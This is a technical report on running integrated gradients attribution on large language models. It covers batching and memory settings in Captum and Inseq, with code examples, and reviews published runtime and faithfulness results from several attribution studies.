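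2. Compute the interpolated input $x' + \alpha_k(x - x')$ for every step and join them all into one batch.
3. Run the model forward and backward on the batch to get one gradient per step.
4. Multiply each gradient by its weight $w_k$ and add up the results.
5. Multiply the sum by $x - x'$.

A single backward pass gives all the gradients for the batch. The pass has to start from one scalar, so the program differentiates the sum of the outputs in the batch. Each output depends only on its own interpolated input, so the gradient of the sum with respect to the $k$-th input is the gradient of the $k$-th output alone. This doesn't work for 200 answer tokens that share the same input, because the pass would return only the sum of their gradients.

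The weights $w_k$ are 32-bit numbers, and PyTorch converts 16-bit gradients to 32 bits when it multiplies them by the weights. The sum over steps therefore avoids 16-bit rounding even if the model runs in bfloat16, but the interpolated inputs keep the precision of the embeddings.

By default, Captum uses 50 steps, Gauss–Legendre quadrature and a baseline of zeros. It processes all the steps in one batch and returns only the attributions. The `method` setting selects any of the other four rules. With `return_convergence_delta=True`, Captum also runs the model at both ends of the path and returns the signed completeness gap for each example. With `multiply_by_inputs=False`, it skips step 5 and returns a weighted average of the gradients, which no longer adds up to the change in the target.

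### What internal_batch_size splits

The `internal_batch_size` setting limits how many interpolated inputs the program processes at once. The total number of these inputs is the number of steps times the number of examples. For one prompt with 50 steps and a limit of 9, the program runs five batches of nine points and one of five. It divides the points and weights of the full 50-step rule among these batches.

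When several prompts are processed together, each batch holds the same steps for all of them. For example, four prompts with 50 steps each make 200 points. With a limit of 9 points per batch, each batch holds two steps for all four prompts, or eight points, so the program needs 25 batches. The limit has to be at least the number of prompts, so a batch for four prompts has at least four points. A user who needs smaller batches has to process the prompts one at a time.

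The setting does not split a long text or reduce the number of steps. When PyTorch's `DataParallel` has copied the model to several GPUs, the program divides each batch among them, so a limit of 8 puts two points on each of four GPUs.

IG cannot work without gradient recording, so turning it off is not an alternative. The user in *Gradient memory Issue* ran IG inside PyTorch's `no_grad` mode and saw no difference. At least in the layer version described next, Captum switches recording back on for every batch.

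### Token indices and the embedding layer

The variant `LayerIntegratedGradients` accepts token indices, which `IntegratedGradients` can't interpolate. It also takes the name of a layer, normally the embedding layer. It runs the model on the real tokens and on the baseline tokens, records the layer's output each time, and then applies ordinary IG between the two recorded outputs. During each of IG's forward passes, a hook (a small function attached to the layer) replaces the layer's output with the interpolated embeddings.

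The class passes the number of steps, the rule and the batch limit to `IntegratedGradients` but computes the completeness gap itself. The two recordings add two forward passes to each run, and computing the gap adds two more. These four passes take as much arithmetic as two steps, or 4% of a 50-step run.

The program requests gradients only at the chosen layer but doesn't freeze the weights, so the user still has to do that beforehand.

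The default baseline of zero here means token index 0, not an embedding of zeros. In GPT-2's vocabulary, index 0 is an exclamation mark, so the path would start from a row of exclamation marks. Supplying the baseline tokens explicitly is safer.

### One run per output token in LLMGradientAttribution

For generated text, Captum has a wrapper called `LLMGradientAttribution`. It accepts a prompt and an optional target answer. Without a target, the model generates up to 25 new tokens.

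The wrapper then runs the attribution method once for each token in the answer. For the tenth token, it appends the first nine to the prompt, runs the model on the combined text, and takes the log-probability of the tenth as the target. With the default 50 steps, a 25-token answer takes 1,250 backward passes and 1,300 forward passes, counting the two recordings for each token as forward passes.

The runs share no forward passes and use no key-value cache. Captum does use a cache by default in its separate wrapper for perturbation methods, which change the input and measure the effect. Those methods need no gradients, so they can reuse the keys and values of the altered prompt while scoring the answer.

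The wrapper also computes a score for the whole answer by adding up the rows for the individual tokens. One IG run on the summed log-probability would give the same result. For the 200-token answer in the earlier example, the loop takes 183 times as much computation as that single run.

Only the prompt tokens receive scores. The earlier answer tokens are the same at both ends of the path, so IG gives them scores of zero, and the wrapper removes them. The scores in each row therefore add up to the change in one answer token's log-probability when the baseline replaces the prompt and the earlier answer tokens stay fixed.

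Some tokenizers add a start marker to every string they encode. If the user supplies the answer as a string, this marker becomes one of the answer tokens and gets its own IG run. The `skip_tokens` setting removes it.

The wrapper passes additional settings on to the attribution method, so `n_steps`, `method` and `internal_batch_size` all work. Setting `return_convergence_delta=True` should fail, however. The attribution method then returns a tuple containing the scores and the gap, and the wrapper calls `.detach()` on it, but tuples have no such method. To see the gap, the user has to call `LayerIntegratedGradients` directly.

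### The Llama 2 tutorial on an 8 GB GPU

Captum's tutorial *Llama2 LLM Attribution* applies both wrappers to a chat version of Llama 2, using the quantization library bitsandbytes. One user ran it with 4-bit weights on an Nvidia RTX 3050 with 8 GB of memory. The program worked until it reached `LLMGradientAttribution`, where it ran out of memory.

The error trace shows that the run did not use `internal_batch_size`, so all the steps were in one batch. The run failed during the forward pass, in a feed-forward block, while bitsandbytes was converting a 4-bit matrix to 16 bits. PyTorch tried to allocate 136 MiB when only 19 MiB was free.

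The tutorial's text names the 7-billion-parameter model, but the size of the request suggests that the user had loaded the larger one with 13 billion parameters:

| Model | Feed-forward matrix | Size at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 × 11,008 | 86 MiB |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,120 × 13,824 | 135 MiB |

PyTorch rounds large requests up to a multiple of 2 MiB, which turns 135 into 136.

At 4 bits each, 13 billion weights take 6.5 GB of the GPU's 8.4 GB. The scaling factors and the parts of the model that stay in 16-bit format take up some of the rest. By the earlier count for frozen weights, the activations need about 6 MB per token per step. A 20-token prompt would need about 0.12 GB for one step, but 50 steps would need about 6 GB, far more than the GPU had left.

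The first setting to try is therefore `internal_batch_size=1`. Even that might fail with the 13-billion-parameter model, because its weights leave so little memory free. Using the smaller model would free about 3 GB. Once `internal_batch_size` is 1, reducing `n_steps` would hardly lower peak memory.

A different remedy, listed in the error message, is PyTorch's `expandable_segments` option, which reduces fragmentation. PyTorch was holding 170.5 MiB of unused memory, more than the amount requested, so the option might have let this allocation succeed. It would not have made room for several more gigabytes of activations. If IG still doesn't fit, `LayerGradientXActivation` can be used with the same wrapper. It computes gradient × input at the embedding layer and needs one gradient per answer token.

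### A Captum configuration for a whole answer

The following code runs IG once to explain the summed log-probability of an answer, then reports the gap. It assumes a Hugging Face Transformers model and a prompt and answer already converted to token indices.

```python
import torch
from captum.attr import LayerIntegratedGradients

model.eval()
model.requires_grad_(False)
n = answer_ids.shape[1]

def answer_log_prob(prompt):
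    answer = answer_ids.expand(prompt.shape[0], -1)
    text = torch.cat([prompt, answer], dim=1)
    out = model(text, use_cache=False, logits_to_keep=n + 1)
    log_p = out.logits[:, :-1].float().log_softmax(-1)
    return log_p.gather(-1, answer.unsqueeze(-1)).sum(dim=(1, 2))

lig = LayerIntegratedGradients(answer_log_prob, model.get_input_embeddings())
attr, gap = lig.attribute(
    prompt_ids,
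    baselines=torch.full_like(prompt_ids, pad_id),
    n_steps=64,
    internal_batch_size=4,
    return_convergence_delta=True,
)
scores = attr[0, :prompt_ids.shape[1]].sum(-1)
```

| Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `model.eval()` | Turns off dropout |
| `requires_grad_(False)` | Freezes the weights, so PyTorch stores fewer activations |
| `use_cache=False` | Stops the model from building a key-value cache that IG can't use |
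| `logits_to_keep` | Computes logits only where the answer needs them (recent Transformers versions) |
| `.float()` | Computes the softmax in 32-bit precision |
| `baselines` | Starts the path from padding tokens instead of token index 0 |
| `n_steps=64` | Sets the number of steps, for comparison with a run at 32 |
| `internal_batch_size=4` | Runs the 64 steps in 16 batches of four |
| `return_convergence_delta=True` | Returns the completeness gap |

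The function doesn't supply an attention mask, so the model treats every token as visible at both ends of the path and at every step. This avoids mismatched masks, which can leave a gap that adding more steps won't remove.

For the example model and a text of 1,200 tokens, processing four steps at a time takes roughly 38 GB including the weights, or 80% of a 48 GB GPU. On a smaller GPU, the user can start with a limit of 1 and raise it as memory allows.

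### How Inseq explains generated text

Inseq takes many of its attribution methods from Captum. In Inseq's source code, the `integrated_gradients` method creates an instance of Captum's `IntegratedGradients` class without setting the number of steps, integration rule or batch limit, so Captum's defaults apply. Because the method works directly on the embeddings, it skips the two recordings that the layer version makes.

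If the user supplies only a prompt, the model first generates an answer. For each token in the answer, Inseq runs IG on all the text before it, then moves the scores to the computer's main memory so that they don't fill up GPU memory as the answer gets longer. As in Captum's wrapper, the runs share no forward passes.

Inseq scores the answer tokens generated so far as well as the prompt, and its baseline replaces both. Captum's wrapper scores only the prompt and keeps the earlier answer tokens fixed. If an answer contains "New York", for example, Inseq can give "New" a high score when it explains "York", while Captum's wrapper gives "New" no score. The two tools can therefore rank the prompt tokens quite differently, even with the same model, text and number of steps.

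Captum's wrapper always explains the log-probability, while Inseq explains the probability unless the user chooses another function. The two libraries' completeness gaps are therefore on different scales by default. Inseq's built-in alternatives include logits, entropy and the difference between two tokens' probabilities, but not the summed log-probability of a whole answer.

Inseq uses the tokenizer's unknown-word token as the baseline. If the tokenizer doesn't have one, Inseq uses the padding token, or the end-of-sequence token if both are missing. By default, the baseline keeps any end-of-sequence tokens that appear in the text, so their scores are zero.

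### Scores that always add up to one

Inseq keeps every entry of the attribution vectors. In the example with 8 billion parameters, a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer, that means 219,900 vectors of 4,096 numbers. At 32 bits per number, they take about 3.6 GB of main memory. Captum's wrapper adds up the entries for each token immediately and keeps only 200,000 numbers.

To produce the scores it displays, Inseq takes the length of each token's vector instead of the signed sum, then rescales the lengths so that they add up to 1 for every generated token. The displayed scores are therefore all positive, and they would total 1 even if the integral were badly wrong. To check completeness, the user has to request the gap or add up the original vectors.

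This display dates from version 0.3.3. Earlier versions showed sums, which could be negative, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*. The developers changed this partly because a 2022 study found that vector lengths were more faithful to the behaviour of transformer models.

Sarti and colleagues released the current version of Inseq, 0.7.1, on March 6, 2026. The source code in the online documentation is older than version 0.7, but the loop has probably not changed much, because Gitpedia lists interactive visualizations and new aggregators as the main additions in 0.7.0, released a month earlier.

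### Quantized and distributed models in Inseq

Since version 0.4.0, Inseq can apply methods that need a backward pass to models with 8-bit weights. In the release notes' example, gradient × input on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 took less than 6 GB of GPU memory. Version 0.5.0 added support for 4-bit models and for models that run through Petals, a system that divides a model's layers among computers on the internet. Version 0.6.0 added support for several GPUs.

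The Petals example in Ecosyste.ms uses saliency, which takes a single gradient, to explain one answer token from a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. With IG, each of the 50 steps would require sending activations across the network in one direction and gradients in the other. The release notes don't include timings for either method.

Quantized models and models with a device map, which assigns layers to particular GPUs, stay where the user loaded them. Inseq logs a warning if a program tries to move them. Methods that need access to a model's internal values don't work with distributed Petals models, but IG doesn't need that access.

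### An Inseq configuration for a few answer tokens

Inseq runs IG separately for every token, so the best way to save time is to explain fewer tokens. This code limits the analysis to part of an answer, such as a date. `hf_model` is a Transformers model that the user has already loaded.

```python
import inseq

hf_model.requires_grad_(False)
model = inseq.load_model(
    hf_model, "integrated_gradients", tokenizer=model_name
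)
out = model.attribute(
    prompt,
    prompt + answer,
    attr_pos_start=start,
    attr_pos_end=end,
    logprob=True,
    n_steps=64,
    internal_batch_size=4,
    return_convergence_delta=True,
)
gaps = out[0].step_scores["deltas"]
scores = out[0].target_attributions.sum(-1)
```

Inseq treats the prompt and answer as one text, so the second argument has to begin with the prompt. The two position settings count tokens from the start of the prompt, not the answer. If the date begins after 1,150 tokens and takes up three, `start` is 1150 and `end` is 1153. Attributing only the date takes 192 steps, compared with 12,800 for all 200 answer tokens.

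Setting `logprob=True` changes the target from probability to log-probability. Inseq passes `n_steps`, `internal_batch_size` and `return_convergence_delta` directly to Captum. `gaps` holds one completeness gap for each explained token, and the last line sums the original vectors to give signed scores. Each step uses slightly more memory than in the Captum example because the model computes logits at every position, although Inseq uses only those at the last one.

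Inseq also has a `batch_size` setting, which divides a collection of texts into groups but has no effect on the steps for a single text. If the user explains eight texts together, `internal_batch_size` must be at least 8. When the user supplies the answers for a generative model, Inseq avoids this requirement by processing one text at a time.

The examples in Inseq's *Interpretability for Sequence Generation Models* are poor templates for a large model. One computes attributions for nine tokens generated by GPT-2, using 500 steps per token and an internal batch size of 50, which takes 4,500 forward and 4,500 backward passes. On an 8-billion-parameter model with 1,000 tokens of text, a batch of 50 steps would need about 264 GB by the earlier estimate.

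### Defaults in Alibi and Xplique

Two other libraries, Alibi and Xplique, also use 50 steps by default, but their default settings limit the batch size. Their IG code was written mainly for TensorFlow, whereas most open language models use PyTorch.

| Default | Captum | Inseq | Alibi | Xplique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Quadrature rule | Gauss–Legendre | Gauss–Legendre | Gauss–Legendre | Trapezoid |
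| Points per batch | No limit | No limit | 100 | 32 |
| Completeness gap | On request | On request | Always returned | Not returned |

Alibi's limit of 100 doesn't reduce memory use for a single prompt, because all 50 steps still fit in one batch. Xplique would split them into batches of 32 and 18. In the example with 1,000 tokens and 8 billion parameters, a batch of 32 steps would still need about 160 GB for activations and logits, so a user of any of the four libraries would have to set a lower limit.

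## Measured time, memory and accuracy on large models

By the FLOP formula, IG with $m$ steps should take about $m$ times as long as gradient × input on the same model, text and GPU. Few papers report the running times needed to check this, and the papers on DeltaTrace and XU-RS don't. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* gives times for IG and gradient × input on film reviews. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) timed both methods in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, a study of reading and brain activity. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* reports accuracy results for IG on models of up to 70 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues applied IG to long reasoning traces.

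| | Film reviews | Brain activity | HETA | Reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral-7B | Seven, with 1 to 7 billion parameters | Four, with 3 to 70 billion parameters | R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPU | One 48 GB RTX 6000 Ada; one 80 GB A100 for 70B | One 80 GB H100 | One 80 GB A100 | Not in the main text |
| Input | Length not given | Contexts of 640 words or slightly more | 512 tokens, 2,048 in some tests | Thousands of tokens |
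| IG steps | 16 | 20 | Not given with the set-up | Not in the main text |
| Target | The answer, "Positive" or "Negative" | Loss on the next word, or error in predicted brain activity | A generated token | The final answer |
| Steps per batch | 8 | Not given | Not given with the set-up | Not in the main text |

### Sixteen steps on film reviews

The film-review paper introduces Grad-ELLM, an attribution method that combines gradients with attention. The researchers compared it with methods from Inseq, including IG, on reviews from the IMDb website. These are the average times per review in seconds:

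| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Gradient × input | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| IG, 16 steps | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| ReAGent | 17.50 | 18.70 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 47.80 |

ReAGent and Value Zeroing took roughly two to seven times as long as IG. ReAGent replaces words with alternatives from a second language model, and Value Zeroing blanks out one token at a time. Both need many forward passes.

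Compared with gradient × input, IG took 10.2 times as long on Llama and 11.3 times as long on Mistral, although it computed 16 gradients instead of one. A fixed cost per review would explain the difference. Write $a$ for this cost and $b$ for the time per gradient. On Llama,

$$a + b = 0.63, \qquad a + 16b = 6.45$$

which gives $b = 0.39$ and $a = 0.24$ seconds. On Mistral, the same calculation gives $b = 0.55$ and $a = 0.25$. The two fixed costs nearly agree, as they should if they come from work that every method needs, such as preparing the text, generating the answer and processing the scores. Reading off the attention weights takes no gradients at all and still took about 0.3 seconds on both models.

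DeepLIFT fits this explanation too. It has to process two texts, the input and the reference, and with the fixed overhead subtracted, it took 1.8 times as long as one gradient on Llama and 2.0 times as long on Mistral. Grad-ELLM fits less well, because it also needs a forward and a backward pass but took half as long as gradient × input on Llama.

Batching may also have lowered the ratio, because IG processed the interpolated texts in batches of eight, which saves time when the texts are short. The paper doesn't report whether the times include generating the answer, so the contributions of batching and fixed overhead are unknown.

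All these times are much longer than the arithmetic should take. The paper doesn't give the length of the reviews, but a baseline with random scores between 0 and 1 kept 80 words on average, which suggests about 160 words per review. With the instructions, the input might be 250 tokens. Sixteen gradients on 8 billion parameters would then require about $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP, which would take 0.4 seconds at the GPU's peak 16-bit speed. The measured time was about 18 times as long.

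Numerical precision could account for part of this gap. The paper doesn't state the precision used for the smaller models, and 32-bit arithmetic is about four times slower on this GPU. The number of answer tokens also matters, because Inseq repeats IG for each one. This may also be why Mistral took 40% longer than Llama despite having fewer parameters. Mistral's vocabulary is about a quarter the size of Llama's, so its tokenizer tends to split text, possibly including the answer, into more tokens.

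The researchers chose 16 steps in batches of 8 as a compromise between stable attributions and memory use. They don't report how much memory the runs took. They also ran IG on the 70-billion-parameter Llama with 4-bit weights, which occupy at least 35 GB of the A100's 80 GB, but they don't say how long it took.

### Accuracy on the same models

The longer calculation didn't consistently give better explanations. A deletion test removed the highest-scoring tokens first, 5% at a time, and measured how readily the model's answer changed. An insertion test restored tokens in the same order. Both tests used two sentiment datasets, IMDb and SST2, and BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. In the averages below, higher is better for deletion and lower is better for insertion.

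| Test | Model | Gradient × input | IG | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.265 | 0.245 | 0.231 |
| Deletion | Mistral-7B | 0.260 | 0.252 | 0.238 |
| Insertion | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.144 | 0.153 | 0.213 |
| Insertion | Mistral-7B | 0.143 | 0.152 | 0.224 |

IG was slightly worse than gradient × input in all four comparisons. On IMDb, the dataset used for the timings, its deletion score was even lower than that of random attributions, both on Llama (0.169 against 0.177) and on Mistral (0.173 against 0.189).

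The paper doesn't report a completeness gap or repeat IG with more steps, so 16 steps may have been too few. Inseq's method of combining scores may also have hurt the results. If the researchers used the default, which scores each word by the length of its vector, the ranking mixed words that supported the answer with words that opposed it.

The paper's own tests blank out tokens at random instead of removing them in strict order. The sufficiency test mostly keeps high-scoring tokens and checks how well the model's output distribution survives. The comprehensiveness test mostly removes them and checks how much the distribution changes. In both tests the researchers rescale the scores so that every method keeps, or removes, the same expected share of tokens. Higher is better in both. The averages for the 70-billion-parameter model cover five datasets:

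| Test on Llama-3.1-70B | Attention | Gradient × input | IG | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.619 | 0.595 | 0.601 | 0.510 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.416 | 0.372 | 0.366 | 0.377 |

IG scored 0.006 better than gradient × input on sufficiency, and it had the best sufficiency score of all methods on both sentiment datasets. Its average comprehensiveness score was the lowest of all methods, below that of random scores. On the two smaller models, the averages for IG and gradient × input differed by at most 0.014 on either test, and neither method was consistently better.

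### Next-word prediction on seven models

Proietti and colleagues wanted to know whether the words that help a language model predict brain activity are the same ones that help it predict the next word. Eight people had read a chapter of *Harry Potter* in a brain scanner, one word at a time. The researchers gave the same text to the models and used Captum to compute attributions for both kinds of prediction, with 20 IG steps and a zero-embedding baseline.

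For next-word prediction, the target was the average loss over the tokens of the next word, so each context had a single target. The times for the whole chapter, in hours, minutes and seconds, were:

| Model | Gradient × input | IG, 20 steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-Instruct | 0:34:42 | 0:46:46 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 1:14:23 | 1:56:58 | 1.6 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 0:22:58 | 2:10:00 | 5.7 |
| Gemma-2B | 0:08:26 | 2:30:00 | 17.8 |
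| Mamba-1.4B | 0:07:38 | 3:14:01 | 25.4 |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 0:14:20 | 6:11:32 | 25.9 |
| Falcon3-1B | 0:06:07 | 2:46:16 | 27.2 |

A large fixed cost could explain the Gemma-7B timings but not those for Falcon3-1B. On Gemma-7B, integrated gradients with 20 steps took 57% longer than gradient × input, which uses one gradient. The 19 extra gradients added 42 minutes and 35 seconds, or about 2¼ minutes each, which would leave 72 minutes of the gradient × input run for other work. The same calculation for Falcon3-1B gives over 8 minutes per gradient, which is longer than its entire gradient × input run.

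Something other than the method affected the measured times. Gemma-2B and its instruction-tuned version have the same architecture and size, but IG took 3.2 times as long on Gemma-2B, while gradient × input took a quarter as long. IG also ran faster on Gemma-7B than on Gemma-2B. Batch sizes, software settings or other jobs on the machine could explain these differences, but the paper doesn't report them.

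The memory figures don't help either. Peak memory for Gemma-7B was reported as 2.40 GB with both methods, which can't be the total GPU memory because 7 billion weights take 14 GB at 16 bits and 3.5 GB even at 4 bits. On a second dataset with more brain recordings, the peak was between 26 and 29 GB for every model regardless of size, so the figures may be for the computer's main memory.

### Why the GPU-hours look lower for IG

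The attributions for brain activity took much longer. Proietti and colleagues report a total of 1,890 GPU-hours for gradient × input and 1,148 for IG, which makes IG look cheaper. Adding up the individual runs shows that the totals cover different work:

| Runs | Gradient × input (hours) | IG (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter*, the same seven models | 1,125 | 1,148 |
| *Harry Potter*, Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | – |
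| Moth Radio Hour, a second dataset | 730 | – |
| Shorter contexts, two models | 20 | – |
| Total | 1,890 | 1,148 |

Even for the same seven models, IG took only 2% longer than gradient × input, although it needed 20 times as many gradients. On Gemma-2B, gradient × input took 208 hours and IG took 3.6. For Gemma-7B, the listed times for IG and SmoothGrad, which averages IG over noisy copies of the input, are identical to the second, and the time for gradient × input is exactly 48 hours shorter. At least one of these entries looks like a copying error.

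The extra gradients made little difference to the study's conclusions. Gradient × input also showed that brain activity and next-word prediction depended on largely different words, and that predicting brain activity relied more on meaning and less on grammar. These results are averages over thousands of words, though, so errors in individual scores can cancel out.

### What HETA reports about IG

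HETA combines second derivatives with a measure of how much masking each token changes the output. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* reports that the method takes about 1.4 times as long as gradient-based or perturbation methods, but doesn't name IG or give a number of steps. Its runtime test compares versions of HETA with each other on 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, using a model with 6 billion parameters. The fastest version took 240 seconds.

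That time seems too short for the method. Masking 512 tokens one at a time takes about 512 forward passes per text, as much arithmetic as 256 IG steps. At the A100's peak speed, this would take about 10 seconds per text, or almost three hours for all 1,000. The 240 seconds may cover fewer texts, or the program may have masked fewer tokens. Either way, these figures are not enough to calculate IG's running time.

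The paper's accuracy tests do include IG. One test puts an irrelevant passage from a story before a science passage that contains the answer to a question. The score is the share of attribution on the annotated answer tokens minus the share on the story. IG scored between −0.41 and −0.28 on four models, while HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10.

HETA's scores can't follow this definition, because the difference between two shares of the same total cannot exceed 1. IG's scores are possible but not very informative. If 3 of 60 tokens are annotated and 20 belong to the story, giving every token the same score produces $0.05 - 0.33 = -0.28$.

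The remaining accuracy tests use older versions of the sufficiency and comprehensiveness measures, without the rescaling used in the film-review paper. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* argues that these versions favour methods with higher average scores. On IMDb, random scores did better than IG on sufficiency (0.132 against 0.089), but they kept 80 words on average, compared with 18 for IG.

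The same problem could affect IG's sharpest decline in the HETA paper, where its comprehensiveness on a test of long-range word relationships fell from 1.87 on GPT-J (6 billion parameters) to 0.13 on Llama-3.1-70B. IG may work less well on the larger model, but its scores may also have been more concentrated there, or the number of steps may have been too small.

### Reasoning traces of thousands of tokens

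Wang and colleagues used IG to choose training data. They divided each reasoning trace into segments at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and computed the attribution of every token to the correct final answer. For each segment, they added up the absolute token scores and divided the sum by the square root of the segment's length. About 30–40% of the segments accounted for 80% of the total.

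With the final answer as the only target, the number of gradients equals the number of steps, $J$. The main text gives no value for $J$ and reports no running time or memory use.

On the paper's test problems, sampled answers from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged about 7,600 tokens. The earlier formulas give a rough estimate of $2.5$ to $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP for one step on a trace of that length, including attention. At the peak speed assumed earlier, fifty steps would take 12 to 14 seconds per trace, or about three hours for the 817 traces in the training set. Each step would need roughly 30 GB for activations, so an 80 GB GPU would have to process the steps one at a time.

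To test the scores, the researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on whole traces but computed the training loss only on selected segments. With IG, they selected segments with high total scores, except those where nearly all the scores had the same sign. The table shows average accuracy in percent on six benchmarks, both when the model always chose its most probable token and when it sampled.

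| Segments used for training | Most probable token | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| All | 44.8 | 50.9 |
| Random selection | 45.1 | 50.8 |
| Highest entropy (least predictable) | 44.5 | 51.2 |
| Everything up to the first correct solution | 46.2 | 51.0 |
| Selected with IG | 46.9 | 51.7 |

IG gave the best results, but in both columns it was only 0.7 percentage points ahead of stopping at the first correct solution, a rule that needs no gradients. Some of the benchmarks are small. When decoding used the most probable token, IG scored 13.3 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on AIME24 (four of 30 problems) and 10 points lower on AMC23 (four of 40).

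This comparison doesn't include gradient × input, so it can't show whether a single gradient would have selected equally good segments. The completeness gap would also be a weak check, because the method adds up the absolute values of the scores.

### Weight on early tokens

*Jacobian Scopes* gives only one prompt as evidence that large gradients near a zero baseline make IG overweight early tokens. Proietti and colleagues used the same kind of baseline on seven models with hundreds of words of context, so their results help show how general the problem is.

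For next-word prediction, the words IG rated most influential clustered at the end of the context and, in six of the seven models, also at the very beginning. Gradient × input also produced an early peak, which large gradients near the baseline can't explain because the method uses only the gradient at the real input. On the seventh model, Mamba-1.4B, gradient × input showed an early peak but IG didn't.

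The models themselves may therefore rely on the start of the text. Proietti and colleagues suggest that attention, the way models encode position, or patterns in the training data could cause this. They also found that replacing the highest-scoring words with random ones raised the loss much more than replacing randomly chosen words. This result supports the scores as a whole but doesn't separate early words from late ones. A test that replaced only high-scoring early words could show whether IG exaggerates their influence.

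The plots show how many important words occur at each position but not how much weight each word receives, so IG could still exaggerate the scores of early words, as in the "Columbia" example.

### Measured and predicted ratios

The predictions below count gradients and ignore fixed costs. For DeepLIFT, the prediction comes from the earlier FLOP count.

| Comparison | Predicted ratio | Reported ratio |
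|---|---|---|
| IG (16 steps) to gradient × input, film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 10.2 |
| IG (16 steps) to gradient × input, film reviews, Mistral-7B | 16 | 11.3 |
| DeepLIFT to gradient × input, film reviews | 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.7 |
| IG (20 steps) to gradient × input, next word, Gemma-7B | 20 | 1.6 |
| IG (20 steps) to gradient × input, next word, total for seven models | 20 | 7.0 |
| IG (20 steps) to gradient × input, brain activity, total for seven models | 20 | 1.02 |
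| SmoothGrad (25 gradients) to IG (20 steps), brain activity, total for seven models | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| IG to the single-gradient score in *Jacobian Scopes* | 20 with 20 steps | about 20 |

The film-review ratios are the most credible, because a plausible fixed overhead explains them on both models. The SmoothGrad total is close to the predicted total, but probably by chance, since the times for individual models vary widely. None of the studies varied the number of steps, the text length or the model size on its own, so they don't directly test the formula's scaling.

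Users can get a better estimate for their own hardware by timing IG at two step counts, such as 16 and 32, with the same text and batch size. The difference between the two times, divided by 16, is the time per step. Subtracting the time for all the steps from either run's total leaves the fixed time. For the film reviews on Llama-3.1-8B, the estimates are 0.39 seconds per step and 0.24 seconds of fixed time, so a review would take about 20 seconds with 50 steps and almost two minutes with 300.
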